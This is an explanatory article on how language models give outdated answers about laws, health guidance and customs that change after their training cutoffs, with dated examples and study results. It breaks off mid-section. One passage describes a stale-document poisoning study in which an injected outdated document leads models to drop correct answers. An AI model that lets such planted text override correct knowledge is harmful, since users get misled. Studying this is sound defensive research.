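# Norm changes after training cutoffs: what language models said about COVID-19, Dobbs and other abrupt shifts

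## What can a language model know about a norm that changes after its training?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. Users ask them what people may or should do, such as whether a state may ban abortion, how long to stay at home with COVID-19, or at what age to start having mammograms. The right answers depend on norms, which here means laws, official guidance and customs. Norms change, sometimes overnight, but a model's training stops at some date and people go on using the model long afterward.

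### How a model learns, and where its knowledge stops

To build a language model, a developer gathers an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model is good at predicting the next token in a stretch of text. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model can answer a question about abortion law only because many documents on the subject made some continuations more likely than others. Developers don't enter facts one by one, so there is no single entry for them to look up and replace when the law changes.

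Researchers often score this kind of prediction by perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, so lower is better. Perplexity is $e^H$, where $H$ is the average of $-\ln p$ over a test text and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If $p$ is one quarter every time, the perplexity is 4, the same uncertainty as picking at random among four options.

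In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) trained three small models of the same design on web samples from 2013, 2016 and 2020, then measured their perplexity on sentences from 2011 news articles. The further a model's training text was from 2011, the worse it predicted the news. The test used news that was older than the training text, whereas the cases below involve changes that came after training. It also doesn't separate changes in facts from changes in vocabulary and style. It does show that a model fits the period of its training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on web pages from 2016 to 2019, and Ngo and colleagues note that it could not reliably produce information about anything later.

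A model's training cutoff is the date, as stated by its developer, after which its training data contains little or no text. Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, a guide for software developers, gives two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The training data ran through July 2025, but the model's knowledge was "most extensive and reliable" only through January of that year. A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which its knowledge of a given subject extends, can therefore fall well before the official one.

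### Why a model is already behind when it comes out

After collecting the text, the developer runs the main training, which takes weeks or months. A second round of training then turns a model that predicts web text into one that answers questions helpfully. The developer also tests the model for safety before releasing it. Norms can change during this time. GPT-4 was released in 2023, about a year and a half after its cutoff.

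Developers have since cut this lag a good deal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June, about five months later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September, two or three months later. A newer model does not always have a later cutoff, however. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives Claude Fable 5.2 the same cutoff as its predecessor, June 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Its cutoff was 18 May according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry and so weaker evidence than a developer's own page.

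A model's training data ages more after release than before it. Anthropic promises to keep Claude Fable 5.1 running until at least 1 September 2027, when its training text will be more than a year old. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, commits on its page *GPT-6 Astra* to offering that OpenAI model until at least 8 September 2027, over sixteen months past its cutoff. Models can stay in use much longer than these commitments require. Anthropic's help article *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023, alongside Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026.

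Customers may stay with an old model because it is cheaper or because switching takes work. In September 2026, Anthropic charged a tenth as much for the older, smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic also warns that three of the changes between Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 can break software that relies on the earlier model, so a business has to rewrite and retest its software before it switches. If a developer lets people download a model, they can keep using it because nobody can retire it.

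### Answers with and without a search

A closed-book answer relies on the model's training alone. For a search-enabled answer, the model first searches the web or a database, then writes its reply using the retrieved text. Only a search-enabled answer can reflect a change that came after the training cutoff, unless the user mentions the change in the question.

The same model can give a current answer or an outdated one, depending on whether it can search the web. Claude's web search is a tool separate from the model, and Anthropic notes that an organisation's administrator can switch it off. Two people in different offices could ask the same model the same question on the same afternoon, and one could get an answer based on this week's information while the other gets one based on last year's.

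A model with search can still give an outdated answer. To give a current one, the model (or the product around it) has to run a search, the search has to return a current page, and the model has to follow that page rather than the answer its training makes likely. When Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in early 2023, it warned users that Bing would "sometimes misrepresent the information it finds", a warning quoted in the law firm Manatt's *The Shortcomings of AI for Legal Research*. Because search can change a model's answer, a closed-book test, which measures what the model retained from training, can make a product with good search look worse than it is. A test with search switched on provides little evidence about the underlying model, and its result may not hold for a customer who has search switched off.

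### Law, guidance and custom

Changes in law have a stated date. On 24 June 2022, the US Supreme Court decided *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* and overruled *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had made abortion a constitutional right. The correct answer to "Does the US Constitution protect a right to abortion?" was yes through 23 June 2022 and no from the next day on. This makes it a clean changed-answer question, a test question whose correct answer changed on a known date.

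A model that has no record of a proposed rule can still state the current law correctly. Manatt tested GPT-4 on three recent steps by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. The Commission had proposed to make subscriptions easier to cancel, had asked for comments on its guides to environmental advertising, and had announced that it was exploring a rule against fake reviews. GPT-4 had no record of any of them. Manatt calls this a "huge blind spot", and it is one for a lawyer advising a client on possible changes. But a proposal doesn't change anyone's legal duties, so an answer that leaves it out is incomplete but not outdated. The Commission adopted the subscription rule in October 2024, for example, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. After that, a model with no record of the proposal, the adoption or the ruling could still correctly state which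 rule applied.

Official guidance changes through dated revisions. In April 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of experts whose advice American doctors widely follow, recommended a mammogram every two years from the age of 40. Its 2016 guidance had set the routine starting age at 50 and left screening in the forties to individual choice. The revision has as definite a date as a court ruling, but guidance is only loosely binding, and another body may advise something else on the same day. A question about what the Task Force recommends therefore has one correct answer on any given date, but a question about when to start having mammograms may have several defensible ones.

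Customs change gradually, and no authority announces the change, as when wearing a mask on a train stopped being odd and later became odd again. How many days a week office workers should come in, and whether to tell a colleague that a chatbot drafted an email, vary by country, trade and even age. The best available evidence is usually a series of surveys, which can show that most people did one thing in 2021 and another in 2024, but not exactly when the custom changed.

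These differences limit how firmly anyone can call an answer outdated, which here means that it was correct before a known change and is incorrect after it. Checking this is straightforward for law, given the jurisdiction and the date on which the user asked. It is possible for guidance once the question names the issuing body. It is usually harder for custom. An answer that reflects the habits of 2021 may be outdated in London and still normal in Tokyo, so a critic who calls it outdated should give some evidence that the habit had changed among the people in question.

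### The dates side by side

In a help article, OpenAI gave training cutoffs of October 2019 for the smaller versions of GPT-3 and June 2021 for text-davinci-003, one of the models it grouped under the name GPT-3.5. Manatt quotes OpenAI's statement that the "vast majority" of GPT-4's data ends in September 2021, so the data may include a small amount of later text.

The last three models in the table were in use in late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model, and the company published the accompanying safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 3 September. The dates for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026, and the company's *Model cards* dates that document to 2 September.

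| Date | Change in a norm | Model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | | GPT-3: cutoff |
| 11 March 2020 | World Health Organization (WHO) calls COVID-19 a pandemic; restrictions follow in many countries | |
| June 2020 | | GPT-3: release |
| June 2021 | | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003): cutoff |
| September 2021 | | GPT-4: cutoff |
| 24 June 2022 | *Dobbs* ends the constitutional right to abortion in the US | |
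| November 2022 | | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003): release |
| 14 March 2023 | | GPT-4: release |
| 16 March 2023 | US Copyright Office issues guidance on registering works with AI-generated material | |
| 5 May 2023 | WHO ends the COVID-19 global health emergency | |
| 29 June 2023 | US Supreme Court ends race-conscious college admissions | |
| 1 March 2024 | US health authorities drop the five-day isolation period for COVID-19 | |
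| 30 April 2024 | US Task Force lowers the routine starting age for mammograms to 40 | |
| 20 January 2025 | US president orders federal staff back to the office | |
| 21 January 2025 | US president orders an end to diversity programmes that the government deems illegal, including at federal contractors | |
| March 2026 | | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cutoff |
| 30 April 2026 | | GPT-6 Astra: cutoff |
| June 2026 | | Claude Fable 5.1: cutoff |
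| September 2026 | | All three: release |

The middle column includes almost nothing about custom. The January 2025 order covers only government employees, and the table omits the slower shift in what private employers expect of their staff because that shift has no date.

GPT-4 and *Dobbs* are the simplest example. The model's training data mostly ended in September 2021, the ruling came about nine months later, and OpenAI released the model nearly nine months after that. When Manatt asked, GPT-4 still described abortion as a constitutional right. That answer was correct at the cutoff but about nine months out of date at release. In general, if a norm changes between a model's cutoff and its release, a closed-book answer that repeats the old norm is already out of date at release by the time since the change, and the gap keeps growing afterward.

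GPT-3 was in the same position with the pandemic, which began after its training cutoff and three months before OpenAI opened the model to outside developers. GPT-4's closed-book account of college admissions law, by contrast, was correct when the model was released and became outdated three and a half months later, although the model had not changed. A tester who checked that account in April 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

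Every dated change in the table came more than a year before the cutoffs of the late-2026 models, so there was ample time for it to enter their training data. If one of these models still gives the old answer, the cutoff alone does not explain it. Uneven coverage may be part of the reason. Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge of some domains may stop at January 2025, the month of the two presidential orders and fourteen months before its official cutoff. The volume of older text may also contribute. *Roe* was the law for 49 years, and many web pages from that time still describe it in the present tense as the law.

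## How can an outdated answer be told from an ordinary mistake?

A model can be wrong about a norm because the norm changed or because the model made up a rule that never existed. The user sees a wrong answer either way, but the remedies differ. Newer training text or a web search can correct an outdated answer, but a model that invents rules may keep inventing them even with recent sources.

Even researchers can confuse outdated answers with ordinary mistakes. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model relied on US workplace standards, which set higher thresholds, and did not mention that the European Union had made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024. Pęzik and colleagues treat this as outdated knowledge, but the new EU limit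 did not change the US standards. If the workers were in Europe, the model had applied the wrong jurisdiction's rules, which would have been an ordinary error in 2023 too.

### Was the answer ever correct?

Telling the two apart requires a record of what the norm was, where it applied, and when. A wrong answer is outdated if it matches an earlier entry for the same jurisdiction, and an ordinary mistake if it matches no entry. A match doesn't show why the model gave that answer, since a guess can match the old rule by chance.

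*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) separated outdated answers from other errors on 3,511 questions about who held a post or owned a company in a given year. It compared each answer with the full list of past and present holders in Wikidata, a public database. On questions whose answer had changed since the model's cutoff, the smallest Llama 2 chat model gave a former holder 355 times and a name not on the list 864 times, so 29% of these errors were outdated answers. The share was 48% for one of Google's Gemma 2 models and 14% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. These shares may be a little low, because a gap in the database or an unusual spelling can prevent a real former holder from being matched to the list.

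A model's confidence barely helps to identify outdated answers. Elbadry and colleagues tested methods for detecting which facts had changed since the cutoff, and scored each by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen changed fact above an unchanged one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Methods that rely on the model's confidence, consistency or apparent truthfulness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. A classifier they trained on the models' internal activations scored 0.80 to 0.93, and another separated former holders from unlisted names at 0.89 to 0.99. The activations therefore contain information that distinguishes these cases, but an outside tester cannot read them in a closed product such as ChatGPT, and the largest of the six models had only nine billion parameters.

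### Why "70% wrong" says too little

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions whose correct answers have changed. The model gives the old answer to 55, the new one to 30 and neither to 15. The table compares this model, A, with another model, B. Both are hypothetical.

| Invented example | Old answer | New answer | Neither | Wrong | Old answers as a share of the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
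| Model A | 55 | 30 | 15 | 70% | 79% |
| Model B | 10 | 30 | 60 | 70% | 14% |

Both models are wrong 70% of the time. Model A mostly repeats rules that used to hold, so a current source would probably help it a lot. Model B has a different problem, because most of its answers were never right. The "neither" column should also separate "I don't know" from invented rules, which do much more damage.

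A model can also give the old answer by chance. If each question offers four options, a model that picks its wrong answers at random will choose the old one in about a third of its errors, or 23 out of 70. Model A's 55 is far above that. On a yes-or-no question such as "Does the US Constitution protect a right to abortion?", the only wrong answer is the old one, so a model that guesses at random will seem out of date half the time. A tester learns more by also asking which case or rule the answer rests on.

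Adding questions on norms that have not changed helps distinguish outdated answers from ordinary mistakes. If model A got 90 of these right but only 30 of the questions on changed norms, that would suggest the changes were the cause, provided the two sets were equally hard. If it got only 35 of the questions on unchanged norms right, it would simply be poor at the subject.

### Comparing models with different cutoffs

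If a model with a cutoff before the change gives the old answer and one with a later cutoff gives the new answer, the cutoff probably explains the difference. But the newer model is usually also larger and better in other ways, which could explain it instead.

Researchers can remove that doubt by training the models themselves. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) gave versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 further training on equal numbers of examples from different periods, then tested them all on the same material. Over a five-year gap between training and test material, the score for guessing a US politician's party from a tweet fell by as much as 40 points out of 100, while the score for guessing a restaurant review's star rating fell by about one point. A model's age therefore matters far more for some subjects than for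 others. The tasks involved sorting text, not stating rules, and the world had changed in more than one way. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020.

The stated cutoff dates of commercial models are unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge can run a few months past its stated cutoff, for instance because the developer counts only the main training text and adds user feedback later. *Re-Search* (2026) gives an example: DeepSeek's summary dates some of the training data for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to about May 2025 or earlier, while an outside audit estimated an effective cutoff of July. Asking the model for its cutoff is even less reliable. Grok-4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave November 2023, although Pęzik and colleagues found that its knowledge of the news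 was good until late 2024. A careful tester therefore picks some models with cutoffs well before the change and others with cutoffs well after it.

### Stating the date

A model has no built-in clock, its training text comes from many years, and an undated question doesn't indicate which year's answer the user wants. If the tester adds today's date and the model switches to the new answer, the new norm was already in its training text and the model was defaulting to the older one.

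*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 20,148 questions, each of which had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. The largest Llama 2 model had a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched those for 2019. On a 100-point scale of word overlap, it scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022. The score rose to 27.4 when the researchers added "as of year 2022" and five worked examples with answers from that year. Because they added both at once, the whole gain can't be attributed to the year alone.

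If a model still gives the old answer when told the date, it may lack the new norm, or it may have the norm and not use it. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) told a small open model what year it was, using 351 different years. It then named the right year 94.6% of the time. They also had it continue phrases such as "In 2022 there", where the choice of "was" or "will" shows whether the model treats that year as past. The switch from past to future tense moved to the stated year in only 1.7% of cases. A model can thus repeat today's date and still write as if it were several years earlier.

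Telling a model when advice stopped applying works much better than giving it only the current date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, showed models an old document and asked about it as of two dates, one while its advice still applied and one after. Changing the date made little difference. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, the large Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the large Llama model in at least 47. This is useful for people building products, but it doesn't test whether the model already knew the advice was outdated, because the prompt supplies that information.

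### Switching search on and off

Asking a model the same question with and without search shows where an old answer comes from. If the model gives the old answer only without search, the answer comes from its training, and search corrects it. An old answer that appears only with search comes from the retrieved pages.

That second pattern can be common. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 questions whose answers had changed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They took questions that a model had answered correctly on its own and added one outdated document. A Llama model then abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%, without being told to trust the document. With an instruction to follow it, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The researchers supplied the documents themselves, so these figures don't measure how often a real search returns an outdated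 page. But because such a page can lead a model to abandon a correct answer, a tester should save the pages that the model retrieved.

If a model corrects its answer after a search, the original answer may have been either outdated or invented, because a current page would correct both kinds of error. To tell which it was, the tester still has to check the answer the model gave without search against the dated record of earlier rules.

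### Why a model can miss a change that came before its cutoff

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff and measured it for one source at a time. They took monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and calculated each model's perplexity on every version. The month with the lowest perplexity, whose text the model matched best, was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. For RedPajama, an open model, that month was in 2019, even though its developers had included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in the training data.

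Because RedPajama's training data is public, Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the data were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use. Each new crawl collects old pages again, including copies of Wikipedia articles that other sites made years ago and never updated. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it misses many copies that differ by a few characters or a revised sentence. An old version can therefore appear in the training data many times and the current one only once.

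Two sets of Pythia models come close to an experiment on how duplicated training data affects the date a model matches. The standard training data contained three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and the models trained on it matched that date best. When the developers removed the duplicates for a second set, those models matched an earlier date because older copies from the web made up a larger share of the data.

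Van Adrichem and colleagues report that this perplexity method misses a model's training cutoff by 2.71 years on average, compared with 0.85 years for their own test of verb tenses. The tense test estimates when the training text ends, whereas Cheng and colleagues were measuring which version of a source dominates that text, so the larger error doesn't refute them. If older text outweighs newer text, one would expect the two dates to differ.

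The same lag appears in models' answers. In the study by Elbadry and colleagues, Llama 2 named a former holder 355 times, and in 190 of those cases the person had left the post before the model's cutoff. The cutoff can explain why a model doesn't name the current holder, but not why it fails to name the last one it could have learned about. Zhao and colleagues suspect that too little text about the most recent facts had accumulated by the cutoff.

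Later measurements suggest that the lag varies by model and subject. Pęzik and colleagues asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in the scores. Claude Sonnet 4, from Anthropic, fell from an average of 1.25 out of 2 to 0.93 in February 2023, nearly two years before its stated cutoff, and then to 0.05 in December 2024. It also declined to answer more often after each drop, so some of the loss may reflect caution. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had its only drop in September 2023, nine or ten months before its stated cutoff. In *FinCutBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge ended in February 2025, five months before the end of its training data but on the date up to which Anthropic calls its knowledge reliable. For Google's Gemini, the measured and stated dates were both March 2026. People write about markets every day,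 so a model may be further behind on a subject that gets less new text.

### An audit of Indian contract law

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three products on a change in Indian law that was already more than seven years old. Before 2018, a court could choose either to make a party carry out a contract, a remedy called specific performance, or to leave the other side to claim money. The Specific Relief (Amendment) Act, 2018 made specific performance the normal remedy, with some exceptions.

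In early 2026 the researchers gave 60 short cases to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), to Meta AI through WhatsApp, and to the free version of Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers. They removed names and dates so that the products could not recognise famous cases. They prompted each product to act as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, the statute behind it and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

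| Cases (ten in each group) | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer and acceptance | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Capacity and consent | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Consideration and lawful object | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Discharge and frustration | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Damages and contract terms | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Specific relief and the 2018 amendment | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| All 60 | 53 | 46 | 41 |

John and colleagues emphasise that ChatGPT's score fell from 100% in its two best groups of cases to 70% in the amendment group, where Perplexity scored 60% and Meta AI 50%. They suggest that decades of older judgments outweigh the amendment in the training text, though they say their method cannot establish this. The explanation fits the work on effective cutoffs, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Each product scored only one case lower on the amendment group than on the damages group, where the law was long settled.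 With ten cases, a score of seven is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Some of the ten cases also don't depend on the amendment, since the researchers label one a control and another rests on a 1954 ruling.

The scores also mix the two kinds of error. One case depended on whether the amendment applied to contracts signed before it. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it did not, then recalled that ruling in late 2024 and left the question open. Meta AI treated the matter as settled, with a confidence of 10 out of 10. That is an outdated answer, although a prompt that demands a definite verdict does little to encourage a model to express doubt. In another case, a buyer had hired a replacement without giving the seller the 30 days' written notice that the amended law requires. Perplexity cited a "7-day cure period" that has never existed, which is an ordinary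 error. The marking scheme failed both kinds of answer, and the researchers do not give a count of each, so the amendment group has the same problem as the invented "70% wrong".

The confidence scores did not help identify mistakes. Meta AI rated its confidence at 9 or 10 for all 19 of its wrong answers, Perplexity did so for 9 of 14, and ChatGPT for 4 of 7.

In the paper's second phase, the researchers surveyed 380 Indian law students about their AI habits. They never showed the students any of the audit's answers, so the survey cannot show whether students know when legal AI is wrong, a question raised in the paper's full title. About 79% of the students had come across an invented case citation at least once, and 71% had no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Students who had seen several invented citations rated how often they checked AI answers at 4.2 out of 5 on average, against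 2.8 for those who had seen none. John and colleagues suggest that bad experiences teach students to check. It could equally be that students who check more find more invented citations, and a one-off survey of volunteers cannot show which explanation is right.

The survey covered only invented citations, and the checking habits that expose those may not expose an outdated answer. An invented case is missing from the law reports, but the 2022 ruling can be found there. To catch an outdated answer, a student would also have to search for later decisions. The survey also counted consulting a printed textbook as checking, and a textbook from before 2018 would confirm the old rule.

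## What did models trained before 2020 make of pandemic life?

The best-known language models of 2020 and 2021 were trained on text written before anyone had heard of COVID-19. Google's BERT (2018), which fills in missing words, helped to interpret search queries. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) continues whatever text a user gives it. Its much larger successor, GPT-3, had a training cutoff of October 2019, about two months before the first known cases. But people also used the name GPT-3 for later versions. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024), for example, tested a "GPT-3" (text-davinci-002) whose data ran to June 2021 and so covered more than a year of the pandemic.

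In the spring of 2020, authorities in many countries told people to keep their distance, stop shaking hands and stay at home with even a mild cough. Rules on masks in shops mostly came a little later. These ideas all had precedents. Planners had written about "social distancing" in case of a flu pandemic, many Japanese commuters already wore masks, and doctors had long told people with flu to stay at home. But the older models' training data had no text in which these measures were rules for everybody. Advice to offer an interviewer a firm handshake was fine at GPT-3's cutoff but outdated in much of the world by the model's release in June 2020.

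### Unfamiliar words

Most of the measurements from this period concern vocabulary. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two models of the same design on equal amounts of news. One model's text stopped in September 2017, while the other's included articles from 2018 and 2019. They then tested how well each model predicted other articles from those two years. Perplexity, where lower is better, was 22.45 for the model with older text and 21.11 for the other, a difference of 6%. On a larger news collection the difference was 16%, and it grew with the time between the older model's training period and the articles.

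The older model had much more trouble with new words than the averages show. Lazaridou and colleagues picked out 287 words that were absent from the older training text or at least five times rarer there. They included "Novichok", the nerve agent in the 2018 Salisbury poisonings, and "Ardern", the name of New Zealand's prime minister from late 2017. The older model's perplexity on these words was about 110. The researchers give "COVID-19" as the most notable recent example, but their test articles end in 2019, so the figure doesn't cover it.

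| What the older model had to predict | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All words | 22 |
| All mentions of the new words | 110 |
| First mention in an article | 695 |
| Second mention, with the first still in view | 76 |
| Second mention, with the first out of view | 2,719 |

A model can take only a limited stretch of text into account at once, so it could copy a new word only if the word's first mention was still within that stretch. Earlier mentions didn't help otherwise, because reading an article doesn't change a model's parameters. Updating the parameters by training the model a little more on each article, after it had made its predictions, lowered perplexity on the new words from 110 to 66.

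A version of the model with 60% more parameters predicted better overall but went out of date at the same rate. GPT-3 was several hundred times larger, so the result may not apply to it.

Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024), in *Time Machine GPT*, trained twelve small models from scratch, one for each year from 2011 to 2022, using only news and Wikipedia text that existed by the end of that year. Perplexity on "COVID-19" and "coronavirus" was very high in the models from before the pandemic and very low in the later ones. Virologists had used the word "coronavirus" for decades, but it must have been so rare in ordinary news that the older models gave it a very low probability.

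Drinkall and colleagues measured each word with no text before it, so the result is close to a measure of how often the word occurred in the training data. It can't show how a model would respond to a paragraph about an epidemic, let alone a question about visiting a grandparent.

The same study found that researchers can't easily turn a newer model back into an older one. The team trained its 2022 model further on text from earlier years, but "COVID-19" remained much more familiar to it than to models trained only on pre-pandemic text. To see what a model says about the pandemic without having been trained on text about it, researchers therefore need either a surviving old model or a new one trained only on old text.

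*BioGPT* (2022), a paper about a model trained on biomedical abstracts, includes some of GPT-2's output about COVID-19. Given just "COVID-19", GPT-2 continued with more digits and some web links, as if the name were part of a file name. Given "The treatment of COVID-19", it wrote that this "is similar to that of COVID-20 and COVID-22". Given the start of a sentence about a drug for COVID-19, it described a rare genetic disease. The lack of text about COVID-19 in GPT-2's training data clearly contributed to these responses, but they are ordinary errors rather than outdated answers.

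### Describing the pandemic in the prompt

A model that has never seen a word can still use it if the prompt explains it. In a simple test of this, Lazaridou and colleagues gave two models news articles from 2009 along with questions about them. One model's training text ended in 2008 and the other's in 2009, yet both scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The missing year made no difference because the models could copy the answers from the articles. Giving advice about a new disease is harder because the model has to connect the disease's description with what it learned about earlier ones, and then work out what people should do.

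Thomas Smith, of the company Gado Images, described the virus to GPT-3 and then asked it about the pandemic. Using information that health officials could have had by February 2020, the model correctly answered that the virus spreads through the air and that wearing masks is important, though it also made some mistakes. Smith wrote up the test for the online magazine OneZero, and *GPT-3 Covid-19*, an entry in GPT-3 Demo's directory of GPT-3 applications, summarises it.

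This is plausible, since older writing about flu and SARS already connects respiratory viruses with masks. How impressive it is depends on how much Smith's description revealed, which the summary leaves out, and on the date used to judge the answer. A model can infer that a precaution is sensible without being able to predict the day an authority will adopt it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did not recommend masks for healthy people in February 2020, and changed its advice only on 3 April. If GPT-3 recommended masks for everyone, its answer contradicted the official guidance of February but agreed with that of the summer.

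Other early users wanted jokes. In March and April 2020, people shared lists of imaginary "quarantine houses", each with different occupants or supplies, and asked friends which one they would choose. *Choose Your Quarantine House*, a post on Janelle Shane's blog AI Weirdness, describes giving GPT-3 two handmade examples, one about food and one about entertainment. GPT-3 produced more houses and new themes, but it did not keep to the pattern of four items per house, and one theme, cocktails, ran to 16 houses.

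A later post on AI Weirdness used a joke from the vaccination campaign, in which people finished the sentence "Being vaccinated does NOT mean" with something absurd. The joke plays on real warnings that vaccinated people should stay careful. GPT-3 reproduced the tone of those warnings without any of the precautions, and one of its completions warned against hanging out with bears and wolves. But the human examples were about things like cloning dinosaurs, so a sensible continuation would have been a worse answer to the prompt. Shane also published only favourites. These posts show that GPT-3 could imitate a new format from a few examples, but they are very little evidence of whether it understood the situation behind the format.

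Hamilton and Piper (2022), in *The COVID That Wasn’t*, ran a much larger test with GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on 1,368 articles from the Canadian broadcaster CBC so that it would write in CBC's style. Then they gave it the headline and short description of each of 5,082 CBC articles about COVID-19, from January to May 2020, and had it write the rest. One version of the experiment used only these prompts, and two others added a CDC description of the disease.

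GPT-2 wrote about COVID-19 as a kind of flu. It used "flu" and "strain" far more often than CBC's journalists did, along with words for illness such as "infected" and "sickened". The journalists more often wrote "crisis", "cancelled", "isolation" and "emergency". GPT-2 could describe an outbreak, but it wrote much less about society's reaction, which included the new norms. The comparison covered only emotionally charged words, so it may have missed neutral ones such as "distancing".

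GPT-2's articles were already more negative in tone than the real CBC articles, and adding the CDC description increased the difference. Hamilton and Piper suggest that CBC may have been trying to reassure the public, in which case its coverage is a poor standard for judging the model. But some of the generated articles were confused. Under a headline about Air Canada suspending flights to China, GPT-2 wrote that an appliance plant in Toronto was grounding the planes. A larger model such as GPT-3 would probably have done better.

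Some researchers trained GPT-2 further on text from the pandemic instead of explaining the pandemic in the prompt. Oniani and Wang (2020), in *A Qualitative Evaluation of Language Models on Automatic Question-Answering for COVID-19*, used about 9,000 scientific papers. After this training, their chatbot treated COVID-19 as a disease, but it also listed mule deer among the "wild birds" that had passed the virus to people. *Analyzing COVID-19 Tweets with Transformer-based Language Models* (2021) did the same with tweets. It used GPT-2 because OpenAI did not then let outsiders retrain GPT-3, so they could give GPT-3 information about the pandemic only in the prompt.

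### Did anyone test conduct?

None of these studies systematically tested what a model from before 2020 would say a person should do in a shop, at the office or on a relative's doorstep. Oniani and Wang asked their chatbot twelve questions, including one about what was known about "non-pharmaceutical interventions", which include distancing and masks. But that question called for a summary of research, and the model had by then been trained on pandemic papers.

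The closest thing to a test of whether models knew pandemic customs is the prompt "I keep forgetting to bring a ___", from *TimeLMs* (Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2022). Loureiro and colleagues note that BERT and its relative RoBERTa would barely recognise "COVID-19" or "lockdown". To keep a model current, they trained RoBERTa on new tweets every three months and had each version fill in the blank.

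| Training tweets up to | Three most likely words, in order |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | bag, purse, charger |
| June 2020 | mask, bag, purse |
| September 2020 | mask, bag, purse |
| December 2020 | bag, purse, charger |
| March 2021 | purse, charger, bag |

The word "mask" appears when one would expect, as people in many countries were starting to need one to go shopping. But it drops out of the top three by December 2020, when many of those countries still required masks in shops. The model reflected what people tweeted about, and perhaps by that winter they had stopped tweeting about forgetting their masks. So even here, the measurement follows the norm only loosely. It is also a single example, which the researchers chose to illustrate their method.

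*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) was already examining what such models had learned about right and wrong behaviour. Researchers could have run a proper test at the time by asking models with cutoffs before and after March 2020 about handshakes, masks and visits, with and without a description of the virus. They could also have included questions about manners that the pandemic didn't affect.

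The lack of such a test mattered less in 2020 than it would now, because few people asked these models for advice. BERT could not hold a conversation, and OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021. People with questions about COVID-19 could use purpose-built chatbots, including one from the CDC and one that India ran on WhatsApp. *gpt 3 is no md*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions both and describes how researchers tried GPT-3 as a medical adviser. When the researchers described the symptoms of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, GPT-3 suggested some stretches. Outdated training data does not explain this error, since the correct advice had long been to go to an emergency room.

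## Did models keep giving pandemic-era advice after restrictions ended?

By 2023, when millions of people were asking chatbots for advice, the models had learned from a lot of text about COVID-19. The risk, unlike in 2020, was that a model might keep recommending measures that the authorities had relaxed or dropped. A good test is the question "I tested positive; how long must I stay home?", because the US answer changed in December 2021 and again in March 2024.

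### One question, three answers

In May 2020, University of Utah Health (2020) passed on the CDC's advice that people with symptoms could be around others ten days after the symptoms began, provided they were improving and had gone three days without a fever. By 18 September 2021, the CDC had shortened the fever-free period to 24 hours but kept the ten-day wait (*Quarantine and Isolation*, 2021).

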